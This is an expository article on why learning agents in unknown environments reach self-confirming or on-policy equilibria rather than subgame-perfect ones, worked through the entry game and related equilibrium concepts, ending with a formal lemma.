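# Why agents that learn an unknown environment reach on-policy equilibria and not subgame-perfect ones

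## Strategies, subgames and the moves that are never made

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central concept is equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, that no player has a reason to abandon. In games where players take turns, the standard strict version is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player to act well after every possible sequence of moves, including those that never occur. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1965, and economists now use it routinely.

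A separate line of work in economics and machine learning studies players who start out not knowing a game and learn it by playing. These players get evidence only about the situations they reach, so they can settle into behaviour that is sound in all of those situations but unsound in some they never reach. A game with three outcomes is enough to show how.

### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The entrant moves first. If it stays Out, the game ends with a payoff of 0 for the entrant and 2 for the incumbent. If it goes In, the incumbent can Fight, say with a price war, which gives each firm −1, or Accommodate and share the market, which gives each firm 1. Each firm wants its own payoff to be as high as possible. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through the same game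 with slightly different payoffs, and notes that the challenger could also be a politician seeking the leadership of a party or an animal competing for a mate.

In game theory, a history is a finite record of what has happened so far. The entry game has five histories: the empty history at the start, Out, In, (In, Fight) and (In, Accommodate). In this game a history contains only moves, and each player knows all earlier moves when its turn comes. In other games a history also contains what the players have observed, such as the cards they hold.

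A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, after every history at which that player moves. This requires more than an everyday plan does. A player who moves at the start, and would move again only after opening with B, needs a rule for that later move even if the strategy is to open with A. Osborne concedes that "strategy" is an odd word for such a rule. The rule must cover the later move because other players choose their moves by what they expect to follow, so a move that is never made can still affect how they play.

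Once every player has a strategy, the histories that occur with positive probability form the path of play, and the rest are off-path. If the entrant's strategy is Out, then In is an off-path history, and so are both histories that follow it.

### Two Nash equilibria

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff attainable against what the others are actually doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies each of which is a best response to the rest. In symbols, write *s* for the whole set of strategies, *s*₋ᵢ for everyone's but player *i*'s, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff. Then *s* is a Nash equilibrium if

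*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ.

In the entry game each firm has two strategies that involve no randomness, so a small table holds everything the definition needs, with the entrant's payoff first:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

(In, Accommodate) is a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 1 and would get 0 by staying Out, and the incumbent gets 1 and would get −1 by fighting. (Out, Fight) is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 0 and would get −1 by going In, because the incumbent would fight. The incumbent never has to move when the entrant stays Out, so it gets 2 whatever its strategy and cannot gain by switching from Fight.

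Let *p* be the probability the entrant assigns to the incumbent choosing Fight. Going In has expected payoff −1 · *p* + 1 · (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*, and staying Out has payoff 0, so Out is optimal exactly when *p* is at least 1/2. The game therefore has a family of Nash equilibria in which the entrant stays Out and the incumbent would fight with any probability from 1/2 to 1. The only other Nash equilibrium is (In, Accommodate).

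### Threats that nobody would carry out

In (Out, Fight), the incumbent plans to fight but would not do so if the entrant came In, because fighting would give it −1 and accommodating would give it 1. Fight is part of an equilibrium only because the entrant stays Out and the incumbent never has to choose. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Selten shared with John Nash and John Harsanyi, Mäler said that some Nash equilibria depend on threats or promises that it would not be in a player's interest to keep when the time came. Selten's refinement removes these equilibria.

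It does so using subgames. A subgame is the rest of a game from a given history onward, treated as a game in its own right. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the one that starts after In, where only the incumbent moves. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. (Out, Fight) is not a Nash equilibrium in the subgame after In, because the incumbent gets 2 more there from Accommodate than from Fight. (In, Accommodate) is a Nash equilibrium in both subgames and is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

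Subgame perfection adds requirements to Nash equilibrium only at histories that play does not reach. In a Nash equilibrium, every player already acts optimally at the histories that play does reach, and Osborne gives a short argument for this. Suppose your strategy is a best response at the start, but at some history that play reaches, you could do better by switching. Then a strategy that made the same early moves and switched at that point would have been better from the start, which contradicts the assumption that yours was a best response.

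This is also why the table above does not distinguish the good equilibrium from the bad one. Its two Out cells are identical, and it does not show that the incumbent chooses after seeing the entrant's move. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten makes the general point that a table of strategies and payoffs does not contain the information that subgame perfection depends on.

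This conclusion also depends on the incumbent being free to choose its response after the entrant enters. If the incumbent could commit in advance to fighting, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 2. In an exercise by Osborne, an army holding an island does better if it burns the bridge behind it, because an enemy that knows the army cannot retreat will not attack.

### Backward induction

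In a game that must end, we can find subgame-perfect equilibria by working backward from the last moves to the first. At each move, we work out what the player would do, taking the later choices as given. In the entry game the incumbent would accommodate, so In is worth 1 to the entrant and Out is worth 0, and the entrant chooses In.

*Games with Sequential Actions* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives a slightly longer game. Player 1 opens with A or B. After A, player 2 chooses between C, with payoffs (3, 8), and D, with payoffs (8, 3). After B, player 2 can end the game with E, at (5, 5), or play F. Player 1 then chooses between G, at (2, 10), and H, at (1, 0). At this last move, player 1 would choose G, for 2 instead of 1. Player 2 expects this, so would answer B with F, for 10 instead of 5. Player 2 would answer A with C, for 8 instead of 3. Player 1 would therefore get 3 from A and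 2 from B, and opens with A. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is A and G for player 1, and C and F for player 2.

The game has two other Nash equilibria without randomness. In one, player 1 opens with B and plans H, which would lower player 1's payoff by one point and leave player 2 with nothing. Player 2 responds to this empty threat by playing E, so player 1 gets 5 instead of the 3 that backward induction gives. In the other, player 1 opens with A and plans H, and player 2 plays C and F. The path of play is A, then C, the same as in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Someone who watched a thousand rounds of either of these last two equilibria would see the same two moves every time, and could not tell which one included the sound plan for the position after B and F.

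Every finite game in which the players know all earlier moves has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, a result that Osborne credits to Harold Kuhn. Backward induction finds one in time proportional to the size of the game tree, which is too slow for many real games. Shoham and Leyton-Brown put the chess tree at around 10¹⁵⁰ positions. Backward induction starts from the last move, so it does not work on games without one, although the definition of subgame perfection still applies to them.

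If the incumbent's payoff from fighting an entrant is raised to 1, the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and accommodating, and (Out, Fight) and (In, Accommodate) are both subgame perfect. The entrant can then no longer work out from the payoffs whether to enter, but experience might tell it. Osborne observes of his own version of the game that a challenger that has met only accommodation over hundreds of plays can reasonably expect more of it, and go In.

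Selten himself came to think subgame perfection too weak. When a game hides some moves from the players, an unreached part of it may contain no proper subgame, so subgame perfection adds no requirement there. In the 1975 paper he called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and gave the old concept its present name. He replaced it with trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a limit of equilibria in which every player has a small chance of making any available move by mistake, so that play has some chance of reaching every part of the game. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, instead required each player to hold explicit beliefs about how the game has gone at every point where it might have to move, on the path or off it, and to act optimally given those beliefs.

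### The same ideas in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the rewards its actions bring. Researchers in this field study many of the same objects under other names. The table adapts and extends a dictionary from *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024).

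| Game theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| player | agent |
| strategy | policy |
| pure strategy, mixed strategy | deterministic policy, stochastic policy |
| payoff, utility | reward, usually summed over time |
| game | multi-agent environment |
| the game together with the other players' strategies | the environment as one agent meets it |
| on the path of play | on-policy |

In the general setting of Wyeth and colleagues, all players act at once in each round, and each then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy maps a player's own past actions, observations and rewards to a probability distribution over its next action. A player's payoff is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less so that the sum stays finite. A game with turns fits this setting if the waiting player's moves have no effect.

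An agent's environment is everything outside it, including the other players. In the entry game, the entrant's environment returns 0 when the entrant stays Out and either −1 or 1 when it goes In, with odds that depend on the incumbent's policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a player's environment does not depend on the player's own policy. So what the incumbent would do after In is a definite fact about the entrant's environment, even if the entrant never goes In. The entrant's policy affects only which facts about its environment it observes.

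"On-policy" usually describes learning from the data that an agent's current policy produces. By extension, an on-policy equilibrium is one that constrains behaviour or beliefs only at histories that play reaches. Subgame perfection requires equilibrium play in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

### Not knowing the players, and not knowing the game

An entrant may know the game, meaning the moves, their consequences and everyone's payoffs, but not know which strategy the incumbent follows. Or it may not know the game itself, including what a fight would cost either firm or even that fighting is possible.

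An entrant that knows the game can infer, without ever having entered a market, that a rational incumbent would accommodate, because the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and −1 from fighting. Payoffs alone don't show what a confused or vengeful incumbent would do. In a game with ties or no last move, even knowing the payoffs and that everyone is rational may not be enough to predict how a player would respond.

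An entrant that does not know the game cannot reason this way, and the incumbent can have a similar problem. If the incumbent knows its payoffs, it can see that Accommodate is better without ever experiencing entry. But if it has to learn its payoffs from rewards and nobody has entered the market, it has never observed the result of either reply and may be wrong about which is better.

Classical game theory mostly assumes a known game. In the late 1960s, Harsanyi extended equilibrium analysis to players who are unsure of one another's objectives, but his players still share a precise model of what they are unsure about. Multi-agent reinforcement learning usually assumes nearly the opposite. An agent does not know the others' reward functions or how the environment responds to actions, and it often knows its own reward function only through the rewards it receives. Wyeth and colleagues study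 both known and unknown games. In the unknown-game setting, a player's beliefs need not even distinguish an opponent from the rest of the environment.

These assumptions determine how an equilibrium can be justified. Osborne describes two interpretations of subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the first, players work out the equilibrium from knowledge of each other's payoffs and rationality. In the second, the equilibrium is a steady state in which long experience has given all players correct beliefs about each other, and nobody wants to change. The steady-state interpretation is the natural one for learners because it requires no knowledge of anyone's payoffs or reasoning. But it has difficulty explaining (Out, Fight), because an entrant that always stays Out has no experience from which to learn that the incumbent would fight. Osborne addresses this by supposing that players occasionally make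 mistakes or deliberately experiment, often enough for each of them to see every response to every history. (Out, Fight) then does not last, because whenever the entrant does enter, the incumbent does better to accommodate.

The outcome then depends on whether the stray moves happen. *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria* (1995) models players who forecast from past play, maximise their immediate payoff, and see only the path of play in each round. They may never learn how others act in parts of the game that play does not keep returning to. An entrant like this that starts with *p* at 1/2 or more has no reason to go In, and while it stays Out it observes nothing that could change *p*. Such a process can settle at a self-confirming equilibrium, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines as one where beliefs are correct along the path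 of play but may be wrong off it. Backward induction selects (In, Accommodate) for players who know the payoffs and trust each other's reasoning.

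## Equilibria that hold only where play goes

An entrant that stays out of the market because it expects a fight can go on expecting one indefinitely. Game theorists define settled states like this in several ways. All the definitions keep Nash equilibrium's requirement that players best respond to their beliefs, but relax its requirement that those beliefs be correct.

### Best responses to beliefs that may be wrong

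In a Nash equilibrium, as Levine and Fudenberg point out, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are exactly correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each strategy is still a best response to the player's beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play.

To state this precisely, let *σ* be the strategies the players actually follow, and let *μ*ᵢ be player *i*'s belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be following. Write *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *μ*ᵢ) for the payoff that player *i* expects from strategy *s*ᵢ, given that belief. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give a definition for games in which players see all earlier moves. In their definition, *σ* is a self-confirming equilibrium if every player *i* has a belief *μ*ᵢ such that,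 for each strategy *s*ᵢ that *i* uses with positive probability:

(a) *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *μ*ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *μ*ᵢ) for every alternative strategy *r*ᵢ, and

(b) *μ*ᵢ gives probability 1 to the others acting as they do in *σ*, at every history on the path of play.

If (b) held at every history, on the path or off it, the definition would be that of Nash equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Levine call this version unitary, because each player has a single belief. They also define a weaker, heterogeneous version for large populations, in which players who use different strategies can hold different beliefs. Each belief has to be correct only about the histories that its strategy reaches. Suppose many entrants face many incumbents in separate markets, every incumbent would accommodate, and each entrant sees only its own market. Half the entrants go In and learn that incumbents accommodate. The other half expect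 a fight and stay Out. Nobody observes anything that contradicts their beliefs, so this is a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium has half the entrants going In, because incumbents that face any entry do best to accommodate, and every entrant that knew this would enter.

An earlier version of the idea is the "conjectural equilibrium" that the economist Frank Hahn described in 1977, in which firms know their profits at the current price but wrongly expect them to fall at any other price. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that this explains why real prices stay put, since firms and their rivals make small price changes all the time and see the results. In his 1987 undergraduate dissertation at Bocconi University, Pierpaolo Battigalli used the same name for a concept equivalent to self-confirming equilibrium in two-player games.

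Players do not always see the whole path of play. Modern versions of Battigalli's concept therefore give each player *i* a feedback function *f*ᵢ, which turns everyone's actions into the message that *i* receives afterwards. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sets out the condition on beliefs. Let *α*₋ᵢ be the others' actual behaviour and *β*₋ᵢ be player *i*'s conjecture about it. If *i* takes action *a*ᵢ, feedback confirms the conjecture when

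Pr(*f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, ·) = *m*) is the same under *β*₋ᵢ as under *α*₋ᵢ, for every message *m*.

A player's own action determines which beliefs its feedback can rule out. An entrant that stays Out receives the same feedback whatever the incumbent plans to do, so that feedback is consistent with any probability of a fight from 0 to 1. If the entrant goes In, it sees the incumbent's reply, and over many rounds only the true probability is consistent with the replies it has seen.

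Kalai and Lehrer (1991), in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, define a close relative for games that players repeat forever, with later payoffs counting for less. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies, and those beliefs give every possible course of play the probability it really has. Write *P*(*σ*) for the distribution over complete plays that the strategies *σ* produce, and *τ*₋ᵢ for the strategies that *i* believes the others follow. The second condition is then

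*P*(*σ*ᵢ, *τ*₋ᵢ) = *P*(*σ*) for every player *i*.

Any statistics a player keeps on the game will only strengthen its beliefs. The definition extends to an agent that does not know what game it is in. Its policy must be optimal for the environment it believes in, and under that policy the believed environment and the real one must produce the same observations with the same probabilities.

### An outcome that a Nash equilibrium also produces

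In the entry game, suppose the incumbent would accommodate entry, but the entrant is sure the incumbent would fight and so stays Out. The entrant is wrong only about what follows In, which is never played, and the incumbent correctly expects no entry. So (Out, Accommodate) is a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would get 1 by going In.

The outcome, though, is the same as in the Nash equilibrium (Out, Fight). Fudenberg and Levine credit Battigalli with showing that every unitary self-confirming equilibrium of a two-player game has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, provided neither player is mistaken about the odds of any chance events. The reason is that we can replace what each player would do at off-path histories with what the other player believes it would do. Beliefs were already correct on the path, so the path and the payoffs stay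 the same. Each player's strategy was already a best response to the behaviour it believed in, and it now faces that behaviour, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. In the entry game, the replacement changes Accommodate to Fight.

The entrant stays out for different reasons in the two equilibria. In (Out, Fight), the incumbent plans to fight even though fighting would hurt it. In (Out, Accommodate), the incumbent plans sensibly, but the entrant wrongly expects a fight. Fudenberg and Levine find the second kind of explanation more believable in a simple model of monetary policy. A policymaker gets 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation, and the public would choose low unemployment under either policy. The policymaker wrongly believes that low inflation would bring high unemployment, so it chooses high inflation and, by these numbers, gets 2 instead of 3. A Nash equilibrium can produce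 the same outcome only if the public would respond to low inflation by choosing high unemployment, which it has no reason to do.

Data can also support a false belief. In another of their models, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors, and one investor divides two units of investment between them. Each unit is worth 3 in total under monopoly and 4 under competition. Occasionally one government refuses to grant monopolies, and the investor then puts both units into the other country. An agency that sets policy for both countries sees that those without monopolies get nothing and those with them average 3.3, so it keeps the monopolies. If both countries stopped granting monopolies at the same time, the investor would still invest and each country would get 4. The agency never sees this outcome because the model rules out both governments refusing at once.

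Fudenberg and Levine also find signs of such mistakes in the laboratory. They separate the money that players knowingly give up from the money they lose unknowingly, which they could discover only by trying something else. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the amount responders knowingly gave up by rejecting low offers. In the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or to let the total grow, players who stopped too early lost seven times as much as players who generously gave money away at the end. Subjects in ultimatum experiments typically play only about ten rounds, so those results show ignorance after short experience, but not that it would last.

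### Three players with incompatible beliefs

A game by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps shows that Battigalli's result does not extend to games with more players, contrary to his conjecture. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) presents a version of the game. Player 1 moves first and can either pass or hand the decision to player 3. If player 1 passes, player 2 has the same choice. If both pass, everyone gets 1. If either hands over the decision, player 3 chooses between Left, with payoffs (3, 0, 0) to players 1, 2 and 3, and Right, with payoffs (0, 3, 0), where player 3's payoff from Right is set to 0 for simplicity. Player 3 knows that one of the others handed over the decision but not which one.

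Let *q* be the probability that player 3 would choose Left. Handing over is worth 3*q* to player 1 and 3(1 − *q*) to player 2, and passing is worth 1 to each if the other passes. So player 1 is willing to pass only if it believes *q* is at most 1/3, and player 2 only if it believes *q* is at least 2/3.

Both conditions can hold if players 1 and 2 have different beliefs. Suppose player 1 is sure that player 3 would choose Right, and player 2 is sure that it would choose Left. Both pass, both get 1, and player 3 never moves. Players 1 and 2 are right about everything that happens, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium both would have to be right about *q*, which can't be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, so no Nash equilibrium has both players passing for certain.

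Whatever player 3 would do, at least one of players 1 and 2 could gain by handing player 3 the move. If player 3 would toss a coin, either of them could raise its expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 this way. In the learning model of *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, players can disagree indefinitely about moves that play does not reach.

The rewriting that worked for two players fails here because it would have to give player 3 two different plans. Player 1 believes player 3 will play Right, and player 2 believes player 3 will play Left, but player 3 cannot tell who handed over and so must make the same decision in both cases. If player 3 could tell, it could plan Right after player 1 hands over and Left after player 2 does, so that whoever hands over gets nothing. Player 3 gets 0 either way and would have no reason to change this plan, so players 1 and 2 both passing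 would be a Nash outcome.

Fudenberg and Levine list three other ways a self-confirming equilibrium can have an outcome that no Nash equilibrium has. Different people in the same role may hold different beliefs, as with the half of the entrants that stayed Out. A player may believe that two opponents would coordinate their unobserved moves in a way that independent players could not. Players may also be wrong about chance events that never occur on the path of play.

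### When the outcomes are Nash outcomes

Levine and Fudenberg also defined a stricter notion, consistent self-confirming equilibrium. It requires each player to also be right about what would happen at any history the other players could reach by deviating from the equilibrium. One reason for this requirement is that a player who always follows the equilibrium will sometimes meet an erratic opponent who does not, and will learn from what happens next.

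Consistency rules out the three-player outcome. Player 1 has to be right about *q* because player 2 could hand over the decision, and player 2 has to be right about it because player 1 could do the same, so they can no longer disagree. But consistency doesn't correct the entrant's mistake, because only the entrant's own move leads to the history after In.

The 1993 paper claimed that consistency, along with some other conditions on beliefs, guarantees a Nash outcome. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved this with a counterexample and proved a replacement theorem that uses a stricter condition, "strong consistency". The most useful corollary, which covers games with observed deviators, still holds. In these games, the players can always tell who departed from the equilibrium, and every self-confirming equilibrium is strongly consistent, so its outcome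 is a Nash outcome under the same conditions on beliefs.

The same is true of repeated games in which everyone sees every move. Kalai and Lehrer prove that behaviour in a subjective equilibrium of such a game approximates behaviour in a Nash equilibrium, even when the players' beliefs about the course of play are slightly off. When those beliefs are exactly right on the path, and each player expects the others to randomise independently, the result follows from the rewriting argument, which leaves the path unchanged. If one player alone makes a move that the equilibrium gives probability zero, everybody sees who did it, and the others can respond as that player believed they would. The player then gets what it expected from deviating, which was no better than what it had.

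This result matters for learning because it means that a process that leads to a subjective equilibrium also leads to approximately Nash behaviour. Behaviour matches on the path of play, but the players' plans off the path may be nothing like those in the Nash equilibrium.

### When players do not know their payoffs

The rewriting argument assumes that the players know their payoffs from each combination of moves and are unsure only about one another's strategies. In a modified entry game, going In always gives the entrant a payoff of 1, whether or not the incumbent fights, but the entrant believes the payoff is always −1. It therefore stays Out and gets 0, as it expected. Out is a best response to its belief, and nothing it observes contradicts the belief, so this is a subjective equilibrium.

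No Nash equilibrium of the changed game has this outcome. Whatever the incumbent does, going In earns the entrant 1 and staying Out earns it 0, so in every Nash equilibrium the entrant goes In. The game has only two players, and both see every move, so these conditions together do not guarantee a Nash equilibrium outcome when a player can be wrong about its own payoffs.

The incumbent's choice makes no difference to the entrant in this example, and the entrant would make the same mistake alone. This is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the option it takes. Levine and Fudenberg drew on the analogy with bandit problems in 1993. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2024) relates self-confirming equilibrium for a single decision maker to the long-run behaviour of optimal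 solutions to such control problems.

Similar gaps can arise when agents know their own rewards but see too little of the situation. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) studies games among many agents that learn independently. The paper proves that a subjective approximate equilibrium exists when each agent sees only a summary of the others' situations, but it does not prove that every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the real game. When every agent observes the system's full state, subjective and objective equilibria essentially coincide.

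### The notions in order

The table runs from the weakest notion to the strongest. Every equilibrium in one row also satisfies the rows above it.

| Notion | On the path of play | Off the path of play |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectural equilibrium with limited feedback | Best response to beliefs that fit the player's own feedback, which may leave out some moves | Beliefs and plans can be anything consistent with that best response |
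| Heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium | Each strategy in use is a best response to beliefs that are correct where that strategy leads | As above |
| Unitary self-confirming equilibrium; subjective equilibrium with known payoffs and observed moves | Each player has one belief, correct about the whole path | As above |
| Consistent self-confirming equilibrium with one belief per player | As above | Beliefs are also correct wherever the other players could lead by departing |
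| Nash equilibrium | Best response to correct beliefs | Beliefs are correct everywhere, but players may plan to act badly |
| Subgame-confirmed Nash equilibrium | As above | Play is also self-confirming in each subgame one step off the path |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | As above | Strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame |

Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs everywhere, but it is weaker than subgame perfection because it allows bad plans at points that play never reaches, such as the incumbent's plan to fight entry in (Out, Fight).

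Rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium does not fit this order. Dekel and colleagues developed it for players who know one another's payoffs and use them to predict unobserved moves. Each player must act optimally at every history that its own strategy does not rule out, and must expect the others to do the same. The incumbent's strategy cannot prevent entry, so the incumbent must plan to accommodate, and the entrant, knowing this, plays In. The concept therefore excludes the Nash equilibrium (Out, Fight).

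It also allows some outcomes that Nash equilibrium excludes. In the full version of the three-player game, player 3's payoff from Right can depend on who handed over the decision. If Right gives player 3 a higher payoff than Left whoever hands over, the others can work out that player 3 would choose Right, so player 2 hands over. But if Right is better for player 3 after one player hands over and worse after the other does, player 3's choice depends on who it thinks handed over. Players 1 and 2 can disagree about what player 3 would think, and both can go on passing. Fudenberg and Kamada, in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, extend this approach to players who see only part of the final outcome and draw inferences about moves they did not observe.

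### Wrong models and undiscovered moves

So far, each player's beliefs have at least been able to fit what it observes. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined Berk–Nash equilibrium for players whose models may all be wrong. As Formenti summarises it, each player responds optimally to the models that come closest to the feedback it receives. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *Q*(*m*) is the true probability of message *m* and *Q*_θ(*m*) is the probability under model *θ*, the player puts weight only on models that minimise

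Σ *Q*(*m*) log [*Q*(*m*) / *Q*_θ(*m*)], summed over all messages *m*.

Suppose four in ten incumbents fight, perhaps because their costs differ, but an entrant can conceive of only two models, one in which one in ten fight and one in which six in ten do. Going In is worth 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. An entrant that starts with the one-in-ten model goes In and sees fights in 40% of markets. The divergence is about 0.31 for that model and 0.08 for the six-in-ten model, so the entrant switches to the latter. Under that model In is worth −0.2, so the entrant leaves a profitable market for good. Its observations were accurate, but it formed a false belief because both of its models were wrong.

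The players in Berk–Nash equilibrium do not suspect their models. Formenti's 2026 master's thesis at ETH Zürich gives them that suspicion. Each player has a set of models that it can defend but fears that none is right. It evaluates an action under a model *q* by considering every alternative *p*, with a penalty *c*(*p*, *q*) that grows with the distance between them:

min over *p* of { expected payoff under *p* + *c*(*p*, *q*) }.

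It then combines these evaluations across its models. In a self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification, each player responds to a set of models that it cannot rule out from its feedback, and its response is optimal by this cautious standard.

Suppose an entrant has one model, in which the incumbent fights with probability 0.4, and the penalty is 4(*p* − 0.4)². Under that model, In is worth 0.2. The sum of the expected payoff and the penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.65, where it is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05. The entrant therefore stays Out, although In is worth more than Out under the model it considers most defensible. While it stays Out, it gets no feedback that could make it more confident in that model.

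More informative feedback shrinks the set of action profiles that can be equilibria in Formenti's framework. Caution has a less regular effect. In an earlier model by Battigalli and colleagues, players are unsure which of several models is right but trust that one of them is. If players can observe their payoffs, greater aversion to this uncertainty can only add equilibria. Formenti shows that this result does not hold in general once players fear that all their models are wrong, and he gives extra conditions that restore it. Even a Nash equilibrium may not be self-confirming in his framework if players randomise, because randomising is optimal only when a player finds two actions equally good, and the fear that all the models are wrong can make one action look worse.

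Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend subjective equilibrium to reinforcement-learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to beliefs that include these correlations between its own actions and those of others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would ordinarily do better to defect, whatever the other does. Two copies of one agent can nevertheless cooperate, because each expects its copy to make the same choice.

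A player may also be unaware that some moves exist. For this case, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) adds the condition that players discover nothing new along the path of play. *Self-confirming Games* (2017), an earlier version of the work, shows that a finite game may have no self-confirming equilibrium under this condition.

A variant of the entry game shows how this can happen. Suppose the entrant has never heard of price wars, and the incumbent's payoff from fighting is 2 instead of −1. The entrant expects a payoff of 1 from In, so it goes In. The incumbent fights, and the entrant discovers price wars. So going In is not a steady state. Staying Out isn't one either, because an entrant that hasn't heard of price wars expects to gain by entering. After the discovery, the entrant sees a new game in which it expects −1 from In, and staying Out is a self-confirming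 equilibrium. But an entrant that has never thought of entering the market stays Out from the start and discovers nothing.

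## The argument that unvisited parts of an environment cannot be learned

An entrant that expects a fight and stays out gets no evidence about the fight. Players can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium this way, but this does not rule out a better learner that could learn about the parts of the environment it doesn't visit. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, claim that no learner can do this if it starts out not knowing its environment.

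Leike and colleagues make this argument in commenting on their theorem about several agents in one unending game that none of them knows. Each agent is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between the value it gets and the best value attainable shrinks to zero in every environment of a very large class. They prove that, for any ε above zero, the probability that an agent's policy is an ε-best response then tends to 1. They add that the agents "typically" do not learn to predict what other policies would lead to, and so will "generally" not play ε-best responses in histories they never see. They call this weaker form of equilibrium "unavoidable" when agents start out ignorant of their environment, because agents cannot learn about any part of it that they never interact with.

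The first sentence is a hedged claim about the agents in the theorem. The second is an unhedged claim, given without proof, about any agents that do not know their environment. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the passage almost word for word. Wyeth and colleagues, who extended the paper, restate the theorem but omit the comment.

### Four premises

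The reason that Leike and colleagues give is only part of an argument. An agent that knows nothing about a subgame may still act well there, so "unavoidable" needs more support than "impossible to learn". Four premises are enough:

1. The learner's only information about a subgame comes from reaching it.
2. Play never reaches the subgame, or reaches it too rarely.
3. What the learner observes elsewhere does not settle what happens in the subgame.
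4. The environments that remain possible call for different actions there.

Therefore, no learning rule guarantees good play in that subgame across all possible environments. Subgame perfection requires good play in every subgame, so no learning rule guarantees it either.

Each premise can fail in the entry game. The first fails if someone tells the incumbent its payoffs. The second fails if entrants occasionally come in by mistake. The third fails if the incumbent has been through price wars in other markets and knows that this market works the same way. The fourth fails if accommodating is better in every environment the incumbent considers possible. The methods that reach subgame perfection all drop at least one premise.

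### Two environments with the same data

Suppose the incumbent has to learn its payoffs from rewards, and the entrant stays Out in every round. In environment *μ*, fighting would give the incumbent −1 and accommodating would give it 1. In environment *ν*, these payoffs are swapped. The incumbent receives 2 per round in both environments, so after any number of rounds it has the same data and the same plan for responding to entry. If it plans to fight with probability *q*, its expected payoff after entry falls short of the best reply's by 2*q* in *μ* and by 2(1 − *q*) in *ν*. These shortfalls add up to 2, so one of them is at least 1.

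The same reasoning works for any learner. A learner, including its rules for updating and exploring, is a policy *π* that takes action *a* after history *h* with probability *π*(*a* | *h*). Let *μ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) be the probability that environment *μ* returns observation *e*, which includes the reward, after history *h* and action *a*. Let *P*_μ(*h*) be the probability that *h* occurs when *π* acts in *μ*.

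**Lemma.** Suppose *μ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) = *ν*(*e* | *h*, *a*) for every history *h* that *π* reaches in *μ*, every action *a* that *π* might take there, and every observation *e*. Then *P*_μ(*h*) = *P*_ν(*h*) for every finite history *h*.

The proof goes by induction on the length of the history. The empty history has probability 1 in both environments. Now suppose the claim holds for a history *h*, and extend *h* by an action *a* and an observation *e*. The longer history has probability

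*P*_μ(*h*) · *π*(*a* | *h*) · *μ*(*e* | *h*, *a*)

in *μ*, and the same expression with *ν* for *μ* gives its probability in *ν*. The first factors are equal by assumption, and the second factor is the same because the learner is the same. If either of these is zero, both products are zero. If neither is, then *π* reaches *h* and might take *a* there, so the third factors are equal too.

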